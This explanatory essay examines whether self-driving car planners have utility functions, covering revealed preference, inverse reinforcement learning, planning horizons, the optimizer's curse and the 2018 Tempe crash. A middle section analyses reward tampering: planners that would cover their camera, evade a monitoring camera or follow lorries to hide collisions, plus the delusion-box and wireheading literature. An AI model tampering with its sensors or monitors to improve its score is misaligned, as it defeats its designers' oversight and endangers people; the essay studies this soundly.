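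Knox and colleagues suggest avoiding arbitrary weights by expressing every term in money. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at 11.6 million dollars in 2020. If each unit in the crossing example is one second of delay, and a passenger's time is worth 20 dollars an hour, the cost function should assign a fatal collision about two billion units instead of 1,000. The planner would then stop for eight seconds whenever driving on had more than about a one in 260 million chance of killing the pedestrian. Its forward model would have to estimate probabilities of a few in a billion to apply that threshold.

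## Inferring a utility function from how the car drives

Someone at a pedestrian crossing can't see the car's cost function, but they can watch the car slow down and look for a utility function that would explain its behaviour, as economists do with shoppers. A function fitted this way is called a revealed utility. It summarises the car's choices, while the coded cost function helps to produce them. Someone who says the car has a utility function could mean either.

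### Two readings of "has a utility function"

People's utility functions are ambiguous in the same way, and philosophers and economists have long disagreed about how to interpret them. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Okasha (2015) distinguishes a mentalistic reading, typically adopted by philosophers, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real, from a behaviouristic one, typically adopted by economists, on which they only represent a person's preferences. Okasha prefers the mentalistic reading for describing how people choose, but thinks the behaviouristic one is necessary when decision theory is used to prescribe how they ought to choose.

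In *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, Dietrich and List (2016) defend mentalism against Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's case for "mindless economics". Gul and Pesendorfer hold that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories which imply the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List answer that the second claim wouldn't follow even if the first were true, because a theory can be about more than its evidence, as when archaeologists use pots to develop theories about how people lived. They argue that the best theories of economic choice contain functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs, so economists should provisionally treat those functions as corresponding to something real, as physicists do with quarks. On their account, a belief represents features of the world, and a preference motivates action.

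Engineers don't need such an indirect argument for a driving planner, because they can read its source code. The forward model's output represents the scene, and the coded cost function determines which candidate trajectory the car follows. Identifiable pieces of software therefore fill something like both roles, whether or not the planner has a mind.

Christopher Clarke objects, in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* (2020), that hypotheses about such roles reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs. Suppose a second car had no cost function but an enormous table listing, for every possible sensor reading, the trajectory that the first car's planner would choose. The two cars would drive identically, so if only inputs and outputs matter, either both have a cost function or neither does. But an engineer can alter the first car's driving at every crossing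 by changing its collision cost from 1,000 to 100, and no single entry in the table would do this. The cars therefore differ in a way that matters to anyone who plans to modify the software, even if watching the unmodified cars would never reveal it.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to interpret people's preferences behaviourally. Thoma (2021) argues in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory* that even those who want explanations in everyday psychological terms should do so. Beck (2024) argues in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that the recent philosophical defences of revealed preference fail.

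Dietrich and List also use a distinction from the decision theorist Peter Wakker, which is easier to apply to software because it doesn't mention minds. A paramorphic model correctly describes the choices but not the process behind them, while a homeomorphic model correctly describes both. A revealed utility could fit every choice the car makes and still be paramorphic, and with a planner it is possible to check whether it is.

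### A utility function that fits anything

The simplest revealed utility needs no fitting. For each history of sensor readings and past actions, it assigns 1 to whatever the car does next and 0 to everything else:

*U*(history, action) = 1 if the car takes that action after that history, otherwise 0

The car scores 1 at every step, and any other way of driving would score less, so the car maximises *U* perfectly. The same construction works for PDM-Closed, including its emergency brake, and for a car with jammed steering or a car that stays parked.

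This is compatible with the earlier result that no expected-cost planner could make the choices of a planner with a limit on collision probability, because the recipe changes what counts as an outcome. The earlier result assumed that arriving at cost 3 is the same outcome whichever gamble led to it. In the recipe, an outcome is an action together with everything that happened before it, so no outcome ever comes up twice and the planner can't treat one inconsistently.

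Dietrich and List discuss a milder version of this move, using an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who likes big apples chooses the medium one from a bowl with a large, a medium and a small apple. When the large apple is removed, the guest chooses the small one. No ranking of apples fits both choices, because the guest passes over the small apple for the medium one the first time and does the reverse the second time. The choices do fit a ranking of apples in their contexts. They also fit the explanation that the guest is polite and avoids taking the biggest apple. We can't tell from the choices alone which explanation is right, but Dietrich and List think that calling the guest irrational would be a poor one.

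In PDM-Closed, adding a third candidate trajectory to the batch can reverse the planner's choice between two others, because the scoring formula measures each candidate's progress relative to the rest. An observer who saw the driving but not the code could suppose that the planner had complicated preferences that depended on which other trajectories were available.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used the recipe against a common argument about advanced AI. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) reconstructs the dispute. According to the argument, a system does best by its own standards if it maximises expected utility, so advanced systems will tend to be goal-directed, meaning that they consistently act to make the outcomes they favour more likely. Shah replies that any behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that just twitches on the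 ground maximises the function that assigns 1 to each of its twitches, but it isn't goal-directed. So the fact that a system can be described as maximising expected utility doesn't show that the system is goal-directed.

This is logically correct. If any function on histories and actions counts as a utility function, then a self-driving car can always be described as having one, contrary to the LessWrong post's suggestion that this might be impossible. But the description is empty, because we need to know whether the car will take an action before we can work out that action's utility. The coded cost, however, can be used to predict what the car will do. With a collision cost of 1,000, the car at the crossing should switch from slowing to stopping once slowing carries more than a 0.005 chance of a collision, and an observer can check whether it does.

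One reply to Shah builds on this difference by calling a system's behaviour goal-directed if the most efficient way to predict it is to treat it as maximising some expected utility. A program that predicts the twitching robot by printing "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world and calculates which twitch would maximise *U*, and it predicts just as well. For the car at the crossing, the utility description is more efficient. A rule with two delay costs and a collision cost can reproduce a thousand-entry list of what the car did at past crossings, and can also predict what it will do at the next one, which the list doesn't cover.

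The reply gives the utility description content, but whether the description applies then depends on who is predicting. An engineer with the source code can run the planner and needs no theory of what it maximises. Someone who knows nothing about software may predict a laptop's behaviour best by treating it as if it had goals. Formal measures of goal-directedness are meant to reduce this dependence by fixing the set of models in advance.

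Grace answers Shah differently, accepting that any behaviour could be coherent but denying that coherence therefore has no effect on behaviour. It might still make some behaviours more likely than others. She also argues that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. For example, two parked cars may look the same from outside even though the couple in one is enjoying a chat and the couple in the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The second car will probably move once the couple settles the argument.

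In another of Grace's examples, an assistant program buys a gym membership for 5 dollars a week, upgrades for 7 dollars to one that adds morning classes, and then accepts a dollar off for going only in the evenings. It is paying 6 dollars for less access than it had for 5. If its internal workings weigh money, membership and quality inconsistently, it is losing money by its own standards, even though an observer could say that it likes that sequence of purchases. It or its makers then have a reason to change it. Grace expects such repairs to leave a system much as it was, but more consistent. For example, a system that will trade anywhere between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one is more likely to settle on twelve than to start preferring its exact history of trades. She thinks this pushes systems towards goal-directed behaviour, though she doesn't claim to know how strongly.

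The planner with the probability limit, which abandoned its plan at the green light, fits her account well. The function *U* gives its drive a perfect score, but an engineer who reads the code can see that the side street would have been better by the planner's own costs. The obvious way to remove the conflict is to use a single collision cost, somewhat above or below 333, rather than to add a reward for planning one thing and doing another. The pressure to make this repair acts through the engineer, however, because nothing in the planner detects or corrects such conflicts.

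Readers of Grace's essay objected that she never satisfactorily explains what an internal preference is. Her nearest attempt, in a footnote, refers to a tendency to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which still describes behaviour. This is a serious problem for animals and people, because nobody can look up their preferences. The problem is smaller for a coded planner, but it remains. PDM-Closed's scoring function may not capture all of its preferences, because the emergency brake overrides the score and the candidate generator restricts what the score can apply to. Someone who reads only the scoring function would mispredict the car when the brake takes over, whereas someone who fits a function to the car's driving would at least have those moments in the data.

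### What the driving leaves open

Observers can avoid the empty description by fixing the form of the utility function and leaving only a few numbers to find. At the crossing, suppose an observer knows the costs of delay and the collision probabilities, and wants to know the collision cost *C*. Keeping speed costs 0.01*C*, slowing down costs 3 + 0.001*C*, and stopping costs 8. The car slows down, so

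3 + 0.001*C* < 0.01*C* and 3 + 0.001*C* < 8

The first inequality requires *C* to be above about 333, and the second requires it to be below 5,000. A value of 4,000 would produce the same driving as the coded value of 1,000.

Other crossings can narrow the range. If the car also slows down where both collision probabilities are half as large, *C* must be above about 667. If it slows down where both are three times as large, *C* must be below about 1,667. With enough varied crossings, the observer could get as close to 1,000 as they liked, provided they know the probabilities. The car's choices depend only on probability multiplied by cost. A planner that assigned a cost of 100 to a collision and estimated every probability as ten times higher would compute the same totals and make the same choice at every such crossing. For the same reason, an observer who doesn't know what the forward model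 predicts can't tell a car that puts too low a cost on collisions from one that underestimates their probability.

Machine learning researchers call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines it as modelling another agent's preferences from its observed behaviour, which saves people from writing a reward function by hand. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), one of the founding papers, Ng and Russell work out the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes a reward of zero for everything, because every policy is optimal if no outcome is better than any other.

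If the observer doesn't know the delay costs either, less trivial wrong functions also fit the car's behavior at the crossing. For example, a function that gives slowing down a cost of −1 and everything else, including collisions, a cost of 0 also makes slowing down the best choice. But it describes a car that prefers driving slowly and gives no weight to hitting pedestrians.

To choose among the candidates, researchers add a further criterion. An early one, described in lecture slides by Mario Martin, prefers the reward that maximizes the gap between the best action and the second best. This excludes the zero reward, for which the gap is zero. At the crossing, with the delay costs again known, the criterion selects a collision cost of 800. Raising *C* toward 800 widens the gap between slowing down and the second-best option, keeping speed. Beyond 800, stopping becomes second best, and raising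 *C* further narrows the gap. But the coded value is 1,000, and the engineers had no reason to choose the collision cost that makes slowing down win most clearly.

These methods also assume that the observed driver chooses optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann examine what happens without that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward and a "planner", meaning any procedure, good or bad, that turns a reward into a policy. Many such pairs produce the same policy. For the car at the crossing, one pair consists of the coded costs and a procedure that finds the lowest total. Another has every cost reversed, so that a collision counts as a benefit of 1,000, and a procedure that picks the worst option by that standard. A third has no costs and a procedure that slows down regardless. The paper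 proves that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some of the absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. An observer therefore needs assumptions about how the procedure relates to the reward, and those assumptions can't be inferred from behaviour.

Reading the code removes much of this difficulty for a planner. It rules out the third pair, because the engineers can see that the planner calculates costs and that its choice depends on them. In the reversed pair, the sign is only a label, since finding the lowest cost and finding the highest negative cost are the same calculation, and PDM-Closed maximises a score. If a preference is whatever moves a system to act, as Dietrich and List suggest, then a function that makes the car avoid collisions can't represent a preference for collisions.

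### Options the solver never tried

Even an observer who knows the form of the cost function, the delay costs and the probabilities can infer the wrong collision cost if they are mistaken about the solver. Suppose that, to save time, the solver at the crossing compares only two options, keeping speed and stopping. With the coded collision cost of 1,000, keeping speed has a total cost of 10 and stopping has a total cost of 8, so the car stops. An observer who assumes that the solver also considered slowing down concludes that stopping had a lower total cost than slowing down, which would require a collision cost above 5,000.

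An observer would probably discover the mistake at a quieter crossing. If the collision probabilities there are a fifth as large, keeping speed costs 2 and stopping costs 8, so the car keeps its speed. If the observer assumes that slowing down was also an option, this choice implies a collision cost below about 1,667, which contradicts the first inference. An observer who knew that slowing down was not an option would infer a value above 800 from the first crossing and below 4,000 from the second, a range that contains the coded value. So a utility function of restricted form, unlike the empty one, can conflict with the evidence. But the observer can't tell from the conflict alone what is wrong, and might blame the cost function when the fault lies in their list of options.

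If a solver samples at random and includes slowing down in its batch only half the time, the car will sometimes slow down and sometimes stop in identical conditions. An observer who assumes that both choices were optimal has to conclude that the car is indifferent between them, and therefore that the collision cost is exactly 5,000.

An observer can't see which candidate trajectories a planner considered, because they exist only inside the software, whereas Sen's observer could see which apples were in the bowl. The candidates affect how the car drives. PDM-Closed considers lines at most a metre to either side of the centreline. If it waits behind a parked van that it could pass only by moving out further, an observer might infer a heavy penalty for leaving the lane. The score penalises leaving the drivable area and driving against the traffic, but not leaving the lane or distance from the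 centreline. When Dauner and colleagues removed the candidates to either side of the centreline, without changing how the planner scored trajectories, it did slightly worse on the benchmark.

Yudkowsky made a related point in 2012 in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, which answered the same Karnofsky critique that had prompted the LessWrong post. Karnofsky had described a system like Google Maps that would evaluate every possible action and report the best one. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps doesn't check every possible route, and that he would start with A*, a standard method for searching road networks. A* always extends the partial route with the lowest sum of its length so far and an estimate of the remaining length. If the estimate is never too high, the first complete route it selects is the shortest. If A* took too long, he would try weighted A*, which multiplies the estimate by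 a factor greater than one. Weighted A* usually finishes sooner, but guarantees only that the route is no longer than that factor times the shortest length.

For example, a route through the town centre might take 4 minutes to a halfway point and 4 more to the destination, while the ring road takes 7 minutes to a halfway point and then 2 more. Suppose the program has the correct travel time for every road and estimates the remaining time exactly. Ordinary A* compares 4 + 4 with 7 + 2 and returns the 8-minute route through the centre. Weighted A* with a factor of 2 doubles the estimates, so it compares 4 + 8 with 7 + 4, follows the ring road first, and returns that 9-minute route without completing the one through the centre. An observer who assumes that the program found the best route would infer that it adds a penalty of at least one minute for driving through the centre.

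Yudkowsky concludes that such a system's answer depends on both its utility function and everything else in the algorithm that makes some answers easier to find. He was writing about general artificial intelligence, where finding the true optimum would be hopeless, but his conclusion already applies to a route planner. When a solver doesn't reach the minimum of the LessWrong post's *f*(*x*), a function fitted to the car's choices will include the effects of the solver's shortcuts as if they were preferences.

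### How far ahead the planner looks

Even a solver that always finds the exact minimum doesn't guarantee a match, because a receding-horizon planner minimises cost over only a limited stretch of the future. The effect is easiest to calculate for a car that has drifted from the centre of its lane. Let *x* be its distance from the centre and *u* the sideways correction it makes in one step, so that its next offset is *x* + *u*. The coded cost of each step is *x*² + *u*², which gives equal weight to being off-centre and to correcting sharply.

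A planner that looks one step ahead adds the square of the next offset and minimises

*x*² + *u*² + (*x* + *u*)²

Setting the derivative with respect to *u* to zero gives 2*u* + 2(*x* + *u*) = 0, so *u* = −*x*/2. The car halves its offset each time it replans.

Now suppose an observer measures this behaviour and assumes that the planner minimises total cost over an unlimited future, with a cost per step of *wx*² + *u*² for some weight *w*. The lowest total cost from offset *x* then has the form *Sx*², where *S* is a constant that satisfies

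*Sx*² = min over *u* of [*wx*² + *u*² + *S*(*x* + *u*)²]

The best correction is *u* = −*Sx*/(1 + *S*), and substituting it back gives *w* = *S*²/(1 + *S*). For the car to halve its offset at every step, *S* must be 1, so *w* is 0.5. The observer's function, 0.5*x*² + *u*², exactly predicts every correction the car will make, even though the weight in the code is 1.

Looking two steps ahead changes the correction to −0.6*x*, and the same calculation gives a fitted weight of 0.9. As the horizon gets longer, the fitted weight quickly approaches the coded one:

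| Steps ahead | Share of the offset corrected per step | Fitted weight on offset | Coded weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.615 | 0.985 | 1 |
| Unlimited | 0.618 | 1 | 1 |

Control engineers have known this relationship for decades. In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman asked which control laws minimise some quadratic cost, which is the general form of the observer's problem. Marc-Antoine Poubelle, Robert Bitmead and Michel Gevers later showed, in *Fake Algebraic Riccati Techniques and Stability* (1988), how to treat a finite-horizon controller as an infinite-horizon one with different weights. A Riccati equation determines *S*, and theirs is "fake" because it holds only after they adjust the weight on the offset. The adjusted weight is the coded weight, plus the *S* that the planner uses for the future after its next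 move, minus the *S* for a horizon one step longer. In the lane example, these values of *S* run 1, 1.5, 1.6 and so on, so the adjusted weights are 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5 and 1 + 1.5 − 1.6 = 0.9. Poubelle, Bitmead and Gevers used the method to prove that receding-horizon controllers are stable, not to infer anyone's preferences.

Some ways of steering don't fit any weight. A car that corrects by 1.2 times its offset overshoots the centre each time, but by less and less, so it still ends up in the middle of the lane. No value of *w* makes this optimal, because the best correction under a quadratic cost is always smaller than the offset. The recipe with ones and zeros would give this car a utility function too, but the quadratic form is informative because it can't describe every car.

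When a weight does fit, it reflects both the coded cost and the planner's horizon. A planner corrects half its offset if it looks one step ahead with a coded weight of 1, two steps ahead with a weight of about 0.618, or over an unlimited horizon with a weight of 0.5. An observer couldn't tell the three apart by watching them steer. The observer also can't tell whether the short-sighted planner puts too little weight on being in the centre or too much on steering gently, because 0.5*x*² + *u*² and *x*² + 2*u*² rank all the options in the same order.

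Real planners have to deal with obstacles and speed limits, so there may be no simple formula connecting the horizon to the revealed utility, but an observer can still confuse the two. PDM-Closed had trouble with jaywalkers, which researchers blamed on its short horizon. Someone watching the car might have thought the planner assigned a low penalty to hitting people, although its coded score drops to zero if the car hits anyone.

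The fitted weight of 0.5 and the coded weight of 1 with its one-step horizon predict the current car equally well, but their predictions can differ if the car changes. If the engineers install a faster computer and let the planner look two steps ahead, the car starts correcting 60% of its offset instead of 50%, even though the cost function is the same. An observer who took 0.5 for the car's real weight would expect no change. Wakker gives the same reason for preferring models that match the underlying process, in a passage that Dietrich and List quote. A model that matches only the choices is good enough for a fixed set of situations, but not for ones that nobody has thought of yet.

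## Costs computed on a model and events on the street

At the pedestrian crossing, the planner assigns its cost of 1,000 to two boxes overlapping in its forward model, not to a car hitting the pedestrian on the street. The LessWrong post based its argument on this difference. The planner's function scores a simulator's output, whereas "utility", as the forum's writers discussed it, was supposed to apply to the real world.

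### What utility functions take as input

The post's description doesn't fit the technical papers that theorists of artificial agents were publishing at the time. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), written at the research institute Yudkowsky co-founded, defines a utility function as assigning values to the states of an agent's "ontology", the model it uses to predict what its actions will do. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) defines utility on the history of an agent's actions and observations. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) writes that utility would ideally depend on the state of the actual environment, but that computing it this way is impossible. None of the utility functions formally defined in these three papers takes the world itself as input.

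But they share the concern behind the post. De Blanc explains that people who build agents care about changes in the environment, and that any signal the agent processes is only a proxy for those changes. These theorists wanted functions about the world but knew they could only write functions of proxies for it.

The best reply to the post is that every physical decision-maker evaluates outcomes using a model of the world. Hibbard gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight while he writes. He can't hear them, so he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges that they are reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs themselves, but he judges their happiness by consulting his mental model of them. A human driver at the crossing acts on an estimate of where the pedestrian is, and would brake for a convincing cardboard figure. If scoring a model ruled out having a utility function,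 nobody would have one, including the people whose choices decision theory was meant to describe.

Decision-makers therefore differ usefully in what their models' variables refer to and in what keeps those references correct. The post's cannon has almost nothing to keep them correct, because no information about where the ball lands gets back to its solver. The solver assumes a vacuum, so in air the ball would fall short, but the computed miss would still be zero. A gun crew that watches the ball land can raise the barrel. A driving planner resembles the crew, since new sensor data arrive several times a second and move the boxes to where the objects now seem to be. This corrects a box's position, but it can't add a kind of object for which the software has no label.

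Hibbard argues that designers can write the model and the utility function in advance for chess, where they know everything about the environment, but not for the physical world, where they know only some things. There, they have to give the agent specifications to match against whatever model it learns. In his example, utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so the agent has to find something in its model that corresponds to Smith and something that corresponds to his health. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails or keeps learning in case it finds a match.

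A commenter on the post replied that the vagueness of a general intelligence's utility function is a sign of unfinished work. The unfinished work is the matching, which Hibbard carries out for two toy worlds with three true-or-false variables each. For anything larger, he assumes that suitable recognition algorithms exist. The commenter was right that a vague specification needn't be a different sort of thing from a planner's cost function. But the specification can't rank any outcomes until somebody does the matching, and the commenter gave no reason to think that the work will succeed. Driving needed the same work on a smaller scale. Engineers had to turn "person" into a label that software could assign to camera images and laser returns, and they didn't always succeed.

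### Whether covering a camera could lower the cost

A planner that could interfere with its own sensors would act differently depending on what its function refers to. Suppose the car at the crossing can spray foam over its front camera, at no cost, and be blind for a few seconds. It then can't react if the pedestrian steps out, so assume the probability of a collision rises from 0.01 to 0.02 if the car keeps its speed and from 0.001 to 0.006 if it slows down. Stopping is still safe. A clock measures delay, so the foam doesn't affect that part of the cost.

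An engineer could build the planner to minimise a signal. A separate unit processes the camera feed and sends a penalty of 1,000 whenever the image shows the car hitting someone, and the planner searches for the action with the lowest predicted total of penalties and delay. If the planner's forward model is good enough, it predicts that a covered camera will never show a collision. Covering the lens and keeping speed then has a predicted total of zero, which is lower than the total of 4 for slowing down.

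Another design has no separate unit. The planner predicts the camera images that would follow each action and applies its own cost function to them. This protects the cost function from tampering with an external unit, but its input is still an image. An image of foam contains no collision, so the predicted cost is again zero.

A third design scores the predicted state of the road. Its forward model includes the pedestrian at the kerb even when the camera cannot see her, along with the possibility that she will step out.

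| Option | Cost for a planner that scores the signal or the images | Cost for a planner that scores the road |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed, lens clear | 10 | 10 |
| Slow down, lens clear | 4 | 4 |
| Stop, lens clear | 8 | 8 |
| Keep speed, lens covered | 0 | 20 |
| Slow down, lens covered | 3 | 9 |
| Stop, lens covered | 8 | 8 |

The planner that scores the road slows the car when the lens is clear, at a cost of 4. Its best option with the lens covered costs 8, so it would accept an extra cost of up to 4 to keep the lens clear.

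Theorists worked out general versions of these cases around the time of the post. Daniel Dewey, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. In Hibbard's summary, these agents will alter their environment to get the reward whether or not they achieve what their designers wanted. Dewey instead proposes giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions, whose probabilities it updates from what it observes.

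Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box", a device that sits between the world and the agent's sensors and that the agent can reprogram. For an agent with rewards between 0 and 1, they calculate how confident it must be that the box exists before it will use it. Let *P* be that confidence and *r* the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, because if the box exists it can supply a constant reward of 1. Leaving the box alone is worth at most *P* · *r* + (1 − *P*), even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The first quantity exceeds the second once

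*P* > 1 / (2 − *r*)

If honest driving earns 0.5 on average, the agent uses the box once it is more than 67% confident that the box exists. If honest driving earns 0.9, the threshold is 91%. Better driving raises the threshold, but the agent can still pass it by exploring and becoming more confident. An agent that seeks a goal defined on its observations, or seeks to predict them correctly, also uses the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids using it constantly, because faked observations teach it nothing. Hibbard points out that these arguments aren't complete proofs. They also concern idealised agents that no computer could run.

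The first two designs in the car example differ in what the agent loses by tampering. An agent that receives a separate reward can fake it and leave its other observations intact, whereas an agent that scores its observations has to replace them and so blinds itself. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that losing the observations partly discourages tampering, because the agent may need them for later decisions. A car with foam on its only camera would soon lose its lane. If the penalty unit had its own camera, the car could cover that one and still see where it was going. Adding a separate monitoring camera, even as a safety measure, would therefore give this kind of planner a stronger reason to tamper.

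Hibbard proposes the third design as the solution, and one of his toy worlds shows why it works. A switch that the agent can observe directly holds its value for four steps, then resets to a random value. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch. If it watches the switch, it can predict the value on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites its observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. The agent keeps watching because its utility depends on the switch itself, as represented in its model, and it needs observations to estimate the switch's value accurately.

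Of the three designs, the one that scores a simulated road comes closest to having a function about the real road. The other two concern the state of the car's own equipment. The post, by contrast, took the planner's dependence on a simulator as a sign that its function wasn't about the real world.

Hibbard argues from two examples and does not prove his claim for agents in general. His argument also has an exception that matters for driving. In a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. PDM-Closed's constant-speed forecast is deterministic, so if one of its candidate plans involved covering the lens, the score would not penalize that plan for it. Although PDM-Closed scores plans by what it predicts will happen on the road, the car continues to observe the road only because engineers run the sensors continuously.

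Scoring states isn't enough by itself either. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that some utility functions on states directly reward self-delusion. For example, the reading on a collision counter is a state of the world, so a planner that scores the predicted reading can improve its score by disabling the counter. Everitt and colleagues add that the function has to interpret the model's states correctly, and that observations must at least sometimes reveal whether the task is going well.

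The forward model can also remove this benefit, in a less obvious way. If the model moves each box as an object that persists, a hidden pedestrian stays in the calculation. But engineers could train a forward model to predict which boxes the perception system will report next. That model would learn that boxes disappear when the camera is covered, and the same cost function would then favor covering the camera. Whether *h* scores events on the road or sensor reports can therefore depend on *g*, even if the code of *h* is identical.

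This does not show that existing planners tamper with their cameras. Everitt and colleagues say that current learning agents mostly lack the ability to tamper seriously. They give a hypothetical example of a self-driving car that stops driving because it has found a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. To tamper, a planner would need both an action that affects the sensors and a forward model that predicts the effect. Ordinary trajectories can meet the first condition, because following a lorry closely blocks the view ahead. A planner that scored predicted images and could predict the blocked view would have a reason to drive close behind lorries near crossings.

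### When the model's categories change

A cost function that refers to the road through labelled boxes depends on the labels. De Blanc calls the general problem an ontological crisis, which arises when an agent's utility is defined in terms of one model and the agent replaces that model with a better one that lacks those terms. In his example, an agent maintains a temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms, and then adopts a quantum model that contains no clearly defined atoms. The agent can't evaluate any plan until its old utility function is translated into the new model's terms.

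He proposes a translation for simple models with a finite number of states. A computer program searches for mappings from new states to old ones and back, so that each model can be used to reproduce the other's predictions about movement and observation as closely as possible. The new utility of a state is then the old utility of whatever it maps to. He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and aims to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best mapping the program found in ten runs matched the ends with the ends and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old interior ones. The right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other position got 0, which agrees with common sense.

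The answer is less satisfying when the goal concerns a category that has split. If the agent had aimed for the second position from the left, the same mapping would assign a value of 1 to that position and about 0.5 to the new middle position. The 0.5 comes from the mathematics of the match and may be unrelated to why anyone wanted the agent in the second position.

A driving planner could face the same problem if an update to the perception software added a label for people on electric scooters. In an invented cost table, hitting a vehicle costs 200 and hitting a pedestrian costs 1,000. De Blanc requires the mapping between the two models to depend only on their structure, not on the names of their states. Scooter riders move more like vehicles than like pedestrians, so a structural match might treat the new category as 70% vehicle and 30% pedestrian and assign it a cost of 440. The engineers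 would want 1,000, because a collision can hurt a scooter rider as badly as a pedestrian. Similarity in movement is a poor basis for translating costs, even though it works well for translating predictions. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it can't handle large models.

An update can cause trouble even if the categories stay the same. Everitt and colleagues describe two models that both assign a 90% probability to state 1 and 10% to state 2. One stores these probabilities as (0.9, 0.1) and the other as (0.1, 0.9). If one model replaced the other, a function that takes those numbers as input would encourage the opposite behaviour, even though the environment had not changed. In a car, the equivalent would be new perception software that lists pedestrians where the old software listed parked vehicles.

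Engineers can prevent this in a coded planner by revising the cost function along with the labels, and they know what the labels are for. But *h* is a utility function over events on the street only in combination with a particular perception system and forward model. Replacing either can change what the car in effect prefers, even if no one edits a weight.

### Why search favours underestimated costs

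A forward model always contains errors, and a solver tends to select plans that those errors make look better than they are. Suppose ten candidates have the same true cost, and the planner's estimate of each contains an independent error that is as likely to be too high as too low. The solver picks the candidate with the lowest estimate, which is probably an underestimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that an option chosen this way should turn out worse than its estimate on average, even if no individual estimate is biased.

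If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the planner will underestimate the winner's cost by an average of 0.85 when it chooses among three candidates with equal true costs. The average gap would be 1.54 with ten candidates, 1.74 with PDM-Closed's fifteen, and 2.51 with a hundred. A faster computer that lets the planner compare more candidates therefore makes it underestimate the winner's cost by more.

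The gap shrinks as the candidates' true values move further apart. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) gives figures for three options. When the separation between true values is one standard deviation of the error, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Because of a simulation error, the original paper gave an expected disappointment of only 0.22 at one standard deviation.

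When all the candidates have the same true cost, it doesn't matter which one the planner chooses, and only its forecast suffers. The curse does more harm when the planner knows some costs more accurately than others. Suppose it knows that stopping has a cost of exactly 4, and it also considers other manoeuvres whose true cost is 5, which it estimates with errors of standard deviation 1. With one such manoeuvre, the planner wrongly prefers it to stopping 16% of the time. With ten, it wrongly prefers one of them 82% of the time, and with a hundred it almost always does, so in this case searching more thoroughly makes the car drive worse.

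These calculations assume independent errors, but a driving planner's errors often have a common source. PDM-Closed uses one forecast for all its candidate plans. At the crossing, if the forecast leaves out the possibility that the pedestrian steps into the road, the cost of keeping speed falls by 10, the cost of slowing down falls by 1 and the cost of stopping stays the same. The totals become 0, 3 and 8, so minimising cost selects keeping speed, the plan that relies most on the forecast's mistake.

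The usual remedy is to adjust the estimates before comparing them. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper published a year after Smith and Winkler's, says that both papers use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which moves each estimate towards what is typical of comparable options, and moves less reliable estimates further. If engineers believe that the true costs of the uncertain manoeuvres vary around 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have the same standard deviation, each estimate should move halfway to 5. A winning estimate of 3.46, which is typical with ten manoeuvres, becomes 4.23, and stopping wins again. This works for errors whose size the engineers can estimate. It wouldn't help PDM-Closed at the crossing, where the error comes from a possibility that the forecast omits.

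Hibbard recognised that such mistakes are a separate danger from sensor tampering. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that errors in an agent's model carry over into a utility function computed from it, and can cause serious failures less subtle than self-delusion. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. The error is in his model of the object rather than in his preferences.

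### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 45 miles per hour, so she was then more than 100 metres ahead. The software tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path.

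The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how this happened. The software labelled each object and used the label to assign it a likely goal. It expected a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. The software also used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go, but discarded them whenever the label changed.

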